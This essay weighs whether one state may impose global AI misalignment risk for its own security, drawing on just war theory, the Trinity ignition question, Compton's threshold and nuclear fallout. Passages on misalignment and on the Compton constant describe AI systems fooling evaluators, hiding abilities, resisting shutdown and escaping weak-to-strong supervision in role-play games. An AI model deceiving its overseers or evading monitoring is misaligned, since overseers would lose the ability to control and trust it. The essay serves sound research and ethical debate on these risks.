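# The legitimacy of one state imposing global AI misalignment risk for its own security

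## The question and the terms for judging it

A state that races to build very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) before a rival does may protect its people from foreign domination. It may also raise the chance that the AI escapes human control and kills or disempowers people everywhere, most of whom have no vote in that state. Whether a state may take this risk for its own security is a question for moral and political philosophy and for international law. Nuclear weapons raised versions of this question long before AI did.

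In 2026 the states mainly in question are the United States and China. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, gave the security argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He treats a rival getting there first as an outcome to rule out, but he isn't calling for a race at any price, since he asks for slower development in the same essay.

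A loss of control, though, would also harm countries other than the one where it began. Amodei had proposed in an earlier essay that an alliance of democracies coordinate the rules for AI. Jordan Ryan (2026) objected in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that members and non-members would suffer alike from a loss of control. More than 100 participants from 13 countries likewise agreed in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) that an AI malfunction in one place can do harm anywhere.

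Private companies build most advanced AI, but governments decide what the companies may do. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks it is a dereliction of duty for governments to let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". A state that encourages its companies for reasons of national security is more responsible for the result than one that only fails to stop them.

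### Misalignment and superintelligence

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour, and the training goal is often a stand-in for the one they intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. A misaligned system might conceal its actions or resist shutdown. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that such a system can be dangerous without being conscious.

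Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, though Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that there is no agreed definition. It matters here because people may be unable to switch off a misbehaving system that plans better than they do, whereas they can usually correct or switch off a weaker one. Misalignment risk is the chance that a misaligned system escapes human control in this way and causes a catastrophe, at worst human extinction.

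Nobody knows how large that chance is. Some experts dismiss it because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think extinction is plausible. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe when a state races, based partly on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters of that scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many people put the chance of extinction at around 10%. These estimates are opinions rather than measured frequencies. But even a tenth of them would be a far higher risk than airline passengers accept, so a rough figure is enough to raise the moral problem.

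### Four questions that run together

People arguing about the AI race switch between four questions, often within a sentence: whether risking misalignment is wise for the state that does it, whether it is good for the world, whether the state has the right to take that risk on everyone else's behalf, and what it owes to the people it exposes. An answer to one seldom answers the others.

A choice is wise for a state if it serves the state's own interests, and Roussel and colleagues study this with game theory. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries the 15% risk of uncontrolled superintelligence, and pausing carries none. A safe win is worth 1 and uncontrolled superintelligence is worth −C, where C can be any number, including one far above 1 for a state that fears extinction more than it wants supremacy. In the simplest case, a state is certain to win if it races, and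 if it pauses it safely loses everything at stake, for a payoff of 0. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is negative once C exceeds about 5.7, so a state that considers the catastrophe six times as bad as victory is good should pause.

In the full model, neither state knows who will win or what the other will do. Two closely matched states may both race, even when both expect ruin, if each fears the other's head start more. At a higher C, both may prefer a joint pause but fail to agree on one because they don't trust each other. At a still higher C, each does better to pause whatever the other does. So racing is not always the selfish choice, which is the paper's main claim. The model's omissions matter more for legitimacy. It counts only the two states' payoffs and leaves out countries such as Brazil. If racing turned out to be prudent for Washington, that would not settle whether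 Brazilians have a complaint.

If the test is the good of the world, the Brazilians count, at least as entries in a sum. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström works through such a sum for the release of a single AI model. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that number seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still dispute whether one may multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. The sum must also include the cures and wealth that AI may bring. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction because AI might also rescue humanity from other dangers. Someone who fears a world under authoritarian rule could include that among the dangers and accept a higher chance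 of extinction.

But as the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* explains, a theory that only adds up advantages and disadvantages treats putting oneself in danger for some gain as morally the same as putting someone else in the same danger for the same gain, though most people see a large moral difference between them.

*Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) distinguishes whether an institution is good to have from whether it has a right over a particular person, two questions that political philosophers often merge. A firm may be efficient, useful and generous to its customers and still have no right to make you a customer and bill you. That right would have to come from some dealing between you and the firm. Simmons was writing about a state's authority over its own subjects, which includes a right to their obedience, and a state that endangers foreigners is not asking them to obey.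 But much the same step is missing, because benefiting foreigners does not give the state a right to endanger them, and they typically have fewer dealings with it than its subjects do.

Simmons discusses, and argues against, a reply from Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody's rights are secure without a state, so everyone has a duty to live under one, whether or not they ever agreed to. An advocate of racing could argue similarly that if a rival's dominance would end freedom everywhere, the state that prevents it needs no permission from the people it rescues. Simmons objects that a duty to join some state does not by itself give a particular state the right to command me. The argument for racing has a similar gap. Even if somebody must prevent domination, it does not follow that any state with a large enough AI industry may do so by whatever means it likes and at whatever risk to others.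 How serious the gap is depends on how likely and how bad the domination would be, and on whether racing is the only way to avert it.

Finally, a state might have the right to expose others to a risk and still owe them something for it, such as warning, precautions, a share of the gains, or compensation if harm follows. Some philosophers hold that every infringement of a right creates a duty to compensate, even when the infringement was justified. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems in that view for ordinary risks. Extinction adds a worse problem because nobody would be left to give or receive compensation, so a state would have to provide whatever it owes for that risk in advance.

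Legitimacy concerns whether a state has the right to take the risk and what obligations come with taking it. A good outcome would settle neither question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes a bridge that must carry one very heavy transport and has a 50% chance of collapsing unless it is reinforced. Those in charge decide against reinforcing it, and the bridge holds. If only the actual outcome counts, they made the right decision, but hardly anyone believes that. Similarly, a state that raced to superintelligence and avoided catastrophe would have been lucky, and the people it endangered could still ask who had given it permission to take the risk.

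### Consent and the taxi driver

Häggström begins by imagining you in the back seat of a taxi with your two closest family members when a canal bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try jumping the gap. Success would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You say no, of course. Häggström objects that the heads of AI companies, unlike the driver, don't ask the people whose lives they put at risk.

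The example illustrates three terms. Risk imposition means exposing others to a chance of harm they have not chosen. A driver who accelerates without consulting the passengers imposes a risk on them, even if the car lands safely on the far side. Individual consent is each exposed person's own agreement, with the right to refuse, so if one passenger refuses, the car must stay on the bank. Collective authorization is approval on behalf of everyone exposed, through a procedure that does not give each person a veto. If the family had agreed that morning to settle all questions about the journey by majority vote, two of them could bind the third.

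Many people would doubt that a two-to-one vote makes the jump acceptable, at least to save five minutes. This suggests that a procedure needs limits on what it can approve. The car might also fall onto the deck of the waiting ship, whose crew had no part in the family's agreement.

Individual consent is the more demanding standard, and it is unworkable across a whole society. If nobody may expose me to any risk without my agreement, my neighbours and I can forbid each other to drive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as a society of stalemates. Häggström likewise argues that requiring the kind of informed consent doctors must obtain would give everyone a personal veto and prohibit nearly every project that affects many people. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but in August 2025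 he could find no such election.

Even a perfect election of that kind represents only its voters. A 2025 public statement signed by tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". The phrase does not specify which public. To show that the idea has broad support, Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe. If 64% had supported building it before then, the polling would have shown only that Americans were willing to take the risk for themselves.

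A third possibility lies between the veto and the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can give way when the risk is part of a fair system that benefits that person. For example, I accept the danger from your driving because you accept the danger from mine and we both benefit from being able to drive. The AI race fits this pattern badly because very few states can build superintelligence, so most people would bear the risk without being able to impose a similar one on others. Benefits such as cheap medicines and faster growth might make up for this if they reached everyone, but that would depend largely on the state that won.

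### Who bears the risk

The people a state endangers have different relationships to it. Its own citizens have the most say, at least in a democracy, because they can vote. They also have the most to gain, because the race is supposed to protect them. But they face the risk of catastrophe too, and a government that keeps its programme secret has not really asked for their consent.

The rival's citizens face the same catastrophe and gain no protection from the race. Their interests should count even though their government is the threat. If that government is authoritarian, as those who argue for racing assume, its citizens did not choose its policy and could not easily change it.

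The risk also falls on outsiders, who belong neither to the state that takes it nor to its rival. In a race between the United States and China, they number more than six billion. Ryan complains that Amodei's earlier essay mentions the developing world only once, as a recipient of benefits that the democracies might choose to hand out, although many developing countries have weak hospitals and poor cyber defences and so are among the most exposed to misuse of AI. Ryan's standard for a legitimate system is that those who must comply with its rules have had some part in shaping them, and it seems odd to require less for people who could die from a risk that another state takes.

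No procedure would let a state ask future generations for their consent. Extinction would prevent them from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that wrongs them or counts as a loss at all. If it does count as a loss, the expected toll can be far larger. Häggström cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> potential future people on Earth, which would raise the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk from 8,000 lives to 10 billion. Häggström has sympathy for this reasoning but now considers it an impractical detour, since the people already alive give reason enough for caution. Because future people cannot consent, anyone who thinks some such risks are permissible must justify them on another ground, such as what a trustee would accept on future people's behalf.

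### The just war conditions

The oldest worked-out tests for what a state may do to others in its own defence come from just war theory. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Just War Theory* (2014) gives the six traditional conditions for going to war, and keeps them apart from the question of whether a war is prudent or popular. In brief:

- Just cause: there is a grave wrong to resist, usually an actual attack.
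- Proper authority: whoever decides has the standing to take the community to war.
- Right intention: the state fights for the just cause and does not use it as a cover for other aims.
- Last resort: no less harmful means would stop the wrong.
- Proportionality: the evil that war would prevent is great enough to outweigh the harm it would do.
- Reasonable chance of success: fighting has a real prospect of stopping the wrong.

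Several of these conditions apply readily to an AI race. It is fair to ask a government what evil it is resisting and whether a milder course would be enough. But the conditions assume an enemy. The handbook chapter *Last Resort and Proportionality* says that only a great evil to be resisted can be a just cause, and that the war is the means of resisting it. A rival that trains a large AI model has not attacked anyone. Harm from misalignment would also fall as heavily on bystanders and the state's own people as on the rival, unlike force aimed at the rival that hits some bystanders.

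Three of the conditions are hard to apply here. Proper authority concerns whether a government may commit its own community, and gives little guidance on whether it may commit six billion outsiders. A reasonable chance of success normally means a chance of defeating the enemy, but a state could beat its rival to superintelligence and then lose control of it. Proportionality does count the deaths of bystanders, but it was developed for wars that leave survivors, not for the risk of human extinction.

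The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War* observes that when the only alternative to fighting is submission, the question of last resort becomes whether the benefits of fighting outweigh the harms of submitting. Advocates of racing often describe their choice this way, with a rival's rule as the only alternative. If they are right, last resort is no longer a separate test from proportionality. If the two states could agree to pause, or could both go more slowly, it remains a separate test, and a state that had not seriously tried either option would fail it. Even Michael Walzer's exception for a "supreme emergency", which allows a community to break the rules protecting the innocent, requires the danger to be close as well as grave.

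## The Trinity test and the chance of igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, fear of a German atomic bomb led the United States to start the Manhattan Project, a secret programme to build one first. In 1942 some of the project's physicists began to worry that a nuclear explosion might kill everyone on Earth by setting off fusion in the air or the sea. They concluded that the danger was negligible or non-existent. On 16 July 1945 the project carried out the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in the New Mexico desert. Later work confirmed that the atmosphere cannot ignite. The case still bears on AI because a few people had to decide, during a race with a rival, whether a small estimated chance of ending the world was small enough.

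### What the physicists had calculated by July 1945

At a meeting in Berkeley, Edward Teller, who later championed the hydrogen bomb, raised the fear that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that Teller thought a bomb might heat the surrounding air until nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing energy that would fuse more nuclei and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought this very unlikely. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific director, was concerned enough to take a train to Michigan to see Arthur Compton at his holiday home. Compton ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was an expert on how very hot gases cool. He recalled that they concluded further experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite.

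What happened next is harder to establish, because most accounts cite a calculation by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller that dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test. The historian Alex Wellerstein, writing on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, thinks the reasoning before Trinity was probably similar but isn't sure it was the same. He has found references to a 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller but has never seen it. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Teller had put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos and that the results settled it. Wiescher writes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* that secret wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame helped physicists estimate how fast a fireball would lose energy. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

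Jason Matheny, then the director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has instead said that the reassuring calculations came only after the test and that, "by one account", the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of ignition as high as 10%. The evidence for earlier calculations makes Matheny's timing doubtful. The 10% figure may come partly from the bets Fermi reportedly took before the test on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the entire world, which the others understood as a joke.

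Still, the physicists probably had weaker grounds for confidence in July 1945 than the 1946 report suggests. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at Trinity because "our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". Wellerstein points out that Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb and had reason to exaggerate the earlier doubts. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash last longer than expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

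### Why the reaction dies out

Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide extremely hard, which requires enormous temperatures. Even then, a fusion reaction spreads only if it heats the neighbouring air faster than the hot air loses energy. At these temperatures, air consists of bare nuclei and loose electrons. The nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons, which emit it as X-rays when nuclei deflect them. Most of this radiation passes through the surrounding air instead of heating more nitrogen. The hot air therefore loses energy faster than fusion can replace it, and the reaction stops.

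Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy loss to energy gain the safety factor. Any value above 1 means that the reaction dies out. They deliberately overstated the danger by assuming, for instance, that nitrogen nuclei fuse nearly every time they collide hard enough. Even so, at lower temperatures the losses were thousands of times the gains. The factor fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees, which they called a "disquieting feature". But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to close to that temperature. The LessWrong post *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* (2026) works through the report and finds that the Trinity bomb fell short by a factor of roughly a hundred million.

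The report nevertheless ends by leaving open the possibility that the atmosphere could burn in some more complicated way, and says that the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations makes further work on the subject highly desirable". In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured nitrogen fusion and found it less likely than the report had assumed. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore laboratory showed that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a nuclear detonation under any circumstances. By Wellerstein's account, they calculated that the sea could explode only if it held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb in it.

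### Compton's threshold

The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine article in 1959. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the article as saying that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth was above "approximately three in one million". The calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work went on. Compton's figure was an acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a decision-maker would still go ahead. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his view that it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

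Whether anyone used the threshold in 1945 is disputed. Bethe wrote in 1976 that there had never been any probability of ignition, because it "is simply impossible". AI Impacts believes Buck because Compton lived for three years after the article was published, was still lecturing in the last month of his life, and never corrected it. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* suggests that the story is apocryphal, partly because the calculations showed no chance of ignition that could be compared with a threshold. Later accounts also give different numbers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure, while the news report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's figure.

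Bethe and Buck may both be right about the physics. The atmosphere cannot sustain the reaction, so a million repeated tests would not have ignited it even once. But a physicist in 1945 could still ask how likely it was that the calculation contained a mistake, and "three in a million" makes sense as an answer to that, though a remarkably confident one. If there is one chance in a thousand of a serious error, and one chance in a hundred that the air would burn given such an error, the risk is already ten in a million.

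Taken literally, Compton's two statements conflict, because the remark about slavery forbids any chance of extinction and the threshold allows a small one. They are easier to reconcile if Compton was weighing two dangers and thought extinction far worse than Nazi rule. If stopping work on the bomb would have raised the chance of a Nazi victory by ten percentage points, someone who weighs outcomes by their probability and draws the line at three in a million is treating extinction as about 33,000 times as bad as Nazi rule. If the increase would have been only one point, the ratio is about 3,300.

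The acceptable risk depends on how much the risky act reduces the danger from a rival, and that can change. Germany surrendered two months before Trinity, so by July 1945 the Nazi threat no longer justified any risk of extinction, whatever it had justified in 1942. The war with Japan was a weaker reason to continue, since Japan was losing and was in no position to enslave the world. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb* (2019) collects some of the physicists' reactions. Joseph Rotblat saw no point in working on a weapon that was no longer needed against Germany. Robert Wilson said later, "I thought we were fighting the Nazis, not the Japanese particularly", and could not understand why he had not walked away. Neither man was talking about atmospheric ignition, but their point applies to it. A government that accepts a risk because of a rival should reconsider when the rival's threat shrinks.

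### Seven thousand expected deaths

A three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere is close to the chance of dying in a single skydive. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the risk amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Few people would approve a weapons test that was certain to kill 7,000 bystanders around the world, though some might if they believed it would end a war that was killing many more.

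If future people are counted, the same three-in-a-million chance implies between 30 million and 3 × 10<sup>48</sup> expected deaths, based on estimates cited by AI Impacts that between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>54</sup> people are still to come. The upper figure depends on humanity spreading through space or living as computer simulations, and with that many future people, almost nothing is safe enough. Häggström points out that even a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup> can then produce trillions of expected deaths. He suspects that crossing a street is more likely than that to start a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. A rule strict enough to forbid a 10<sup>-30</sup> risk would therefore forbid crossing the street, so the rule must be flawed.

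This is one reason some philosophers reject expected values when the probabilities are tiny. The problem resembles Pascal's Wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet however unlikely God's existence is. A large enough stake outweighs every ordinary consideration, and the decision then depends on a probability nobody can estimate. Häggström had the same worry, so he did not treat 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk as decisive.

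That seems too cautious for Compton's case. Regulators routinely deal with probabilities of this size. Engels and colleagues cite American limits of one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and one damaged core per 10,000 years for nuclear reactors. The doubts about expected value are much stronger at 10<sup>-30</sup> than at three in a million, and stronger for people who may never exist than for the 2.3 billion who did. The figure of 7,000 doesn't depend on such a tiny probability or on future people.

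The physicist Adrian Kent applied similar arithmetic to a particle collider in 2000. Physicists had examined the collider's safety after media reports made members of the public fear that it might destroy the Earth. The main concern was that it could create a harmful exotic form of matter. A group at CERN, the European physics laboratory, put an upper bound of two in a hundred million on the chance of this and called the bound "safe and stringent". Kent replied that this still allowed 120 expected deaths, and that no one would permit an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. Working from ordinary limits on radiation hazards, he proposed a ceiling of 10<sup>-15</sup> a year for extinction, or 10<sup>-22</sup> if future people count. He also wanted the limit agreed in advance, with the participation of experts who had no stake in the experiment. A state fearing conquest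 could argue for a looser limit because the collider was built for scientific curiosity rather than survival, but the state would have to specify how much looser the limit should be.

### From one test to many AI releases

In 2026 the ignition story is part of the debate about the AI race. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" and commented that competition with China could push developers into excessive risks, much as the Manhattan Project went ahead with its test despite the fear of ignition. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* argues that Los Alamos was not that reckless, because its scientists investigated the danger under pessimistic assumptions and ruled it out with reasonable certainty before continuing. This is a fair correction to the popular story, although it relies on a report from 1946 to show what the scientists knew in 1945.

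Häggström had drawn a closer parallel a year earlier. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 said the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström finds this eerily similar to the last sentence of the ignition report, and notes that both times the people in charge went ahead. The timing weakens the comparison a little, because the physicists wrote their sentence after the explosion, while OpenAI published its own when it released the model.

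The physicists also had a well-tested theory that let them calculate an upper limit on the danger. AI developers have no such theory, and no agreed method for calculating the chance that an AI system escapes human control. Häggström argues that testing a model before release cannot supply one. Testers can try only a fraction of the situations the model will meet, and a model clever enough to be dangerous might also be clever enough to hide what it can do. Testing also requires running the model, so developers take some of the risk before they have the results. He therefore puts the burden on developers to prove, before deployment, that the risk is small.

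How small an acceptable risk must be is a matter of judgement. Aaronson's limit is a 2% risk of extinction from AI. He calls this kind of personal threshold a Faust parameter. His is more than 6,000 times Compton's threshold and amounts to 160 million expected deaths among people now alive. Häggström says only that his own threshold is far above 10<sup>-30</sup> and far below the present risk, which he puts at 10% or more.

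He also warns that if a 2% risk is acceptable for one new model, it would seem to be acceptable for the next one too, and for every competitor's models. The chance of surviving *n* releases is then 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below one half at the 35th release. To keep the total risk within 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of no more than about 0.06%. Similarly, if two governments each take a 2% risk for the sake of security, and each treats that as the total risk, they expose everyone else to a risk of nearly 4%.

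This sum assumes that every release carries an independent risk. Trinity was different, because the uncertainty concerned a single fact about nitrogen. Once it was clear that the air would not burn, repeating the same test added no further risk. If the danger from AI depended on one such fact, surviving the first releases would be good evidence that later ones were safe. But new models are usually more capable than old ones, so confidence in the old ones doesn't automatically carry over. The better comparison is with bigger bombs. Wiescher and Langanke describe how the fear of ignition returned when the United States moved on to underwater tests and hydrogen bombs, since the 1946 reassurance covered only bombs "now under consideration".

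### The Compton constant

The physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control, as Compton is supposed to have calculated the chance of igniting the atmosphere. Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology call this probability the Compton constant. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", he told reporters. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he also thinks that a standard method shared by several companies would create political pressure to act on the result.

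The paper takes a first step by studying how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which a guard tries to detect or contain an opponent. In one, the opponent hides a flaw in a computer program and the guard inspects the code. In another, the opponent role-plays an attempt to escape from a fictional AI company. The researchers measured how skill at each game rises with general ability, then used the results to model a chain of supervision, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. For a gap in ability of 400 points on the rating scale used in chess, at which the stronger player wins about ten games in eleven, even the best modelled chain succeeded only 9.4% of the time in the escape game, 10.0% in the hidden-flaw game and 13.5% in Mafia, a party game of deception. It succeeded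 51.7% of the time in a debate game, where a judge tossing a coin would score 50%.

These results are not yet estimates of the Compton constant, which the researchers say will require more realistic tests. They instructed the opponents to misbehave, so the results measure how often supervision fails against a hostile system, not how likely a real system is to be hostile. If one superintelligent system in ten were misaligned in this way, the chance of escape would be about a tenth of the failure rate. The method also extends a trend measured on existing models to systems that don't exist. And an escape might not cause extinction, so the constant isn't strictly the risk Compton worried about.

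The paper also deals with repeated risk. If the Compton constant is *p* and each failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control after *n* occasions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the same formula that gave 35 releases. The total risk therefore depends on how often the occasions arise as well as on *p*. At 2% an occasion, the chance that humans had lost control would reach 50% in just under three years if the occasions came monthly, and in about 34 years if they came annually. Governments could make the occasions less frequent even if they could not lower *p*. Even if *p* were known, someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and for whom.

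### Deciding in secret

In 1945 a few scientists and officials made that decision for everyone. It isn't clear how far up the government the question went. A reader commenting on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog cites Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine* for the claim that no record shows the scientists raising it with civilian leaders. But one of the scientists complained that the worry had "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", and that officials kept asking about it. The public had no say. In March 1946, eight months after the test, Bethe discussed in print whether air or water could explode.

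Arguably, a risk as small as 10<sup>-30</sup> needs no one's permission, and an impossible event poses no risk to ask about, but this defence depends on the calculation being right. In a secret project, the people who vouch for the calculation are often the same people who want to go ahead. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel-winning physicist outside the field, raised this concern in 1946 before a series of tests that included an underwater explosion. He wrote that the argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. Bridgman did not really expect the sea to explode, but he feared that the public would turn against science altogether if it later learned how flimsy the evidence had been.

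In 1942 there was a strong argument that disclosure would help the enemy. Asking the public whether an atomic explosion might ignite the air would have told Germany that the United States was building a bomb and expected it to work. But the need for secrecy doesn't excuse a failure to consult more widely in private. The project could have asked physicists who had security clearance but weren't working on the bomb to check the calculation, and formally presented the result to elected leaders. The argument was weaker by July 1945, after Germany had surrendered, although advance warning might still have helped Japan.

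A government racing to build superintelligence has less use for secrecy than the Manhattan Project did. Its rival already knows that the project exists, and would learn little about how to build the system from hearing that its makers put the chance of losing control at 2%. The details behind the estimate might have to stay secret because they could reveal how the system works or where it is vulnerable, but the government could mostly disclose the estimate itself and the risk threshold it has chosen.

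## Fallout from nuclear tests and the people who were not asked

The catastrophe that worried the Trinity physicists turned out to be impossible, but the tests that followed did cause a smaller harm. A nuclear explosion in the open air produces radioactive fallout, and winds carry some of it around the world. Between 1945 and 1980 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China carried out such tests for their own security. The fallout reached people in every country, and the testing states did not ask for their agreement.

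### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It governed the islands under a United Nations trusteeship, which obliged it to look after the inhabitants. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that scientists expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT) and got 15, making Bravo the largest American test ever. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the forecast as 5 to 6 megatons and attributes the error to the lithium in the fuel. Only 40% of it was lithium-6, the form the designers were relying on, and the rest contributed far more than they expected. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, the exact reason for the mistake is still classified.

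Los Alamos had earlier ruled out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Its physicists were right about nitrogen, but *The BRAVO Test* attributes their 1954 error to an important fusion reaction they missed, so there was a real chance of a mistake in such calculations.

Bravo's fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. The United States evacuated the atolls of Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik only after the fallout had arrived. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The fallout also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September.

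In 1946, before the first tests at Bikini, the American military governor asked the atoll's 167 inhabitants to leave for the good of mankind. They agreed, though people under military rule were hardly free to refuse. The navy also moved the people of Rongelap that year, but it did not move them before the Bravo test in 1954. Seven weeks after Bravo, Marshallese leaders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or, failing that, to insist on better precautions and payment for the harm. The United States continued testing in the islands until 1958.

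### Counting victims nobody can identify

Most of fallout's victims lived far from any test or have not been born yet. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, tried to count them in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (1958). His main concern was carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon produced when neutrons from an explosion strike nitrogen in the air. It takes more than 5,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, and it enters the body in food.

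Sakharov assumed a steady world population of 30 billion, about ten times that of 1958. Over the next several thousand years, one megaton would deliver a total of 0.00075 roentgen (an old unit of radiation dose) for each of those 30 billion places, shared among the successive people who filled it. He estimated that a dose of one roentgen would cause serious illness or early death in 3 out of 10,000 people, counting hereditary disease, cancer and weakened immunity. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 6,700 victims, or 6,600 with Sakharov's rounding. Strontium and caesium, which do their damage within a generation or two, add half as much again, bringing the total to about 10,000 victims per megaton.

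Sakharov estimated that the tests up to then totaled 50 megatons, which meant 500,000 victims. The physicist Frank von Hippel notes in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (2022) that the total was actually about 95 megatons by then, and that it had reached 440 when atmospheric testing ended in 1980. At Sakharov's rate, 440 megatons means 4.4 million victims, about 3 million of them from carbon-14.

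Von Hippel estimates that carbon-14 causes 1.3 to 5.2 million serious illnesses, using dose estimates from a United Nations committee and risk estimates from the US National Academies. Sakharov came so close partly by luck, because he assumed too large a population and too low a cancer risk, and these errors partly offset each other. The National Academies found no demonstrable hereditary harm from the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the hereditary part of Sakharov's estimate looks doubtful. Since about half of these cancers are currently fatal, von Hippel's range implies roughly 650,000 to 2.6 million deaths over thousands of years.

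All these figures assume that halving a dose halves the risk, however small the dose. If that is right, the number of people harmed depends only on the total dose, so a tiny dose to billions of people can harm as many as a large dose to a few. But if doses below some threshold are harmless, the worldwide toll could be close to zero. Strontium, caesium and similar fallout products gave the average person alive in 1963 a dose of about 1.25 millisieverts, compared with roughly 100 from natural sources over a lifetime.

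No study will settle the matter by counting cases, because the extra cancers are too few to stand out from the rest. In 1996 the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, advised against estimating risks for lifetime doses below 100 millisieverts above the natural background. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls that position untenable. Population studies can reliably detect only increases of about 10% or more. If a disease already kills one person in ten, an exposure could kill one more in every hundred without being detected. A government therefore can't treat the lack of detected victims as evidence that there are none, though this doesn't show that tiny doses are harmful.

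### Pauling and Sakharov against Teller and Latter

The American chemist Linus Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition against testing that more than 11,000 scientists had signed, according to EARTH Magazine's *Nuclear Fallout*. Pauling estimated in 1958 that carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with gross defects, 170,000 stillbirths, and 425,000 deaths of embryos and newborns. Per megaton, that is about three times Sakharov's carbon-14 figure, mainly because Pauling counted lost pregnancies. Pauling cited a 1958 speech by the chemist Willard Libby, who supported testing and had dismissed the added carbon-14 as insignificant compared with the natural amount.

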